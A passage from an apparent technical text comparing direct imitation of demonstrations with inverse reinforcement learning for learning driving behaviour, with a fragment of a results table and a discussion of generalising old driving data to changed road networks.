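| Copying, designed for changing environments | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, with environments chosen by the program | Several | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, copying the simulated experts did slightly better than IRL, even though the experts followed the assumed model exactly and the true reward was linear. IRL had a clear advantage only when the demonstrations came from several well-chosen environments. Most recordings of human driving don't come from environments chosen this way, though different roads and traffic provide some variety.

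Copying is also difficult when the task changes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of using the way people drove in the 1930s to improve a self-driving car. In a town without route C, a car can't copy the driver's choice of C. It has to generalise from what the old and new routes have in common, and the result again depends on which features the analyst compares and how the method combines them.
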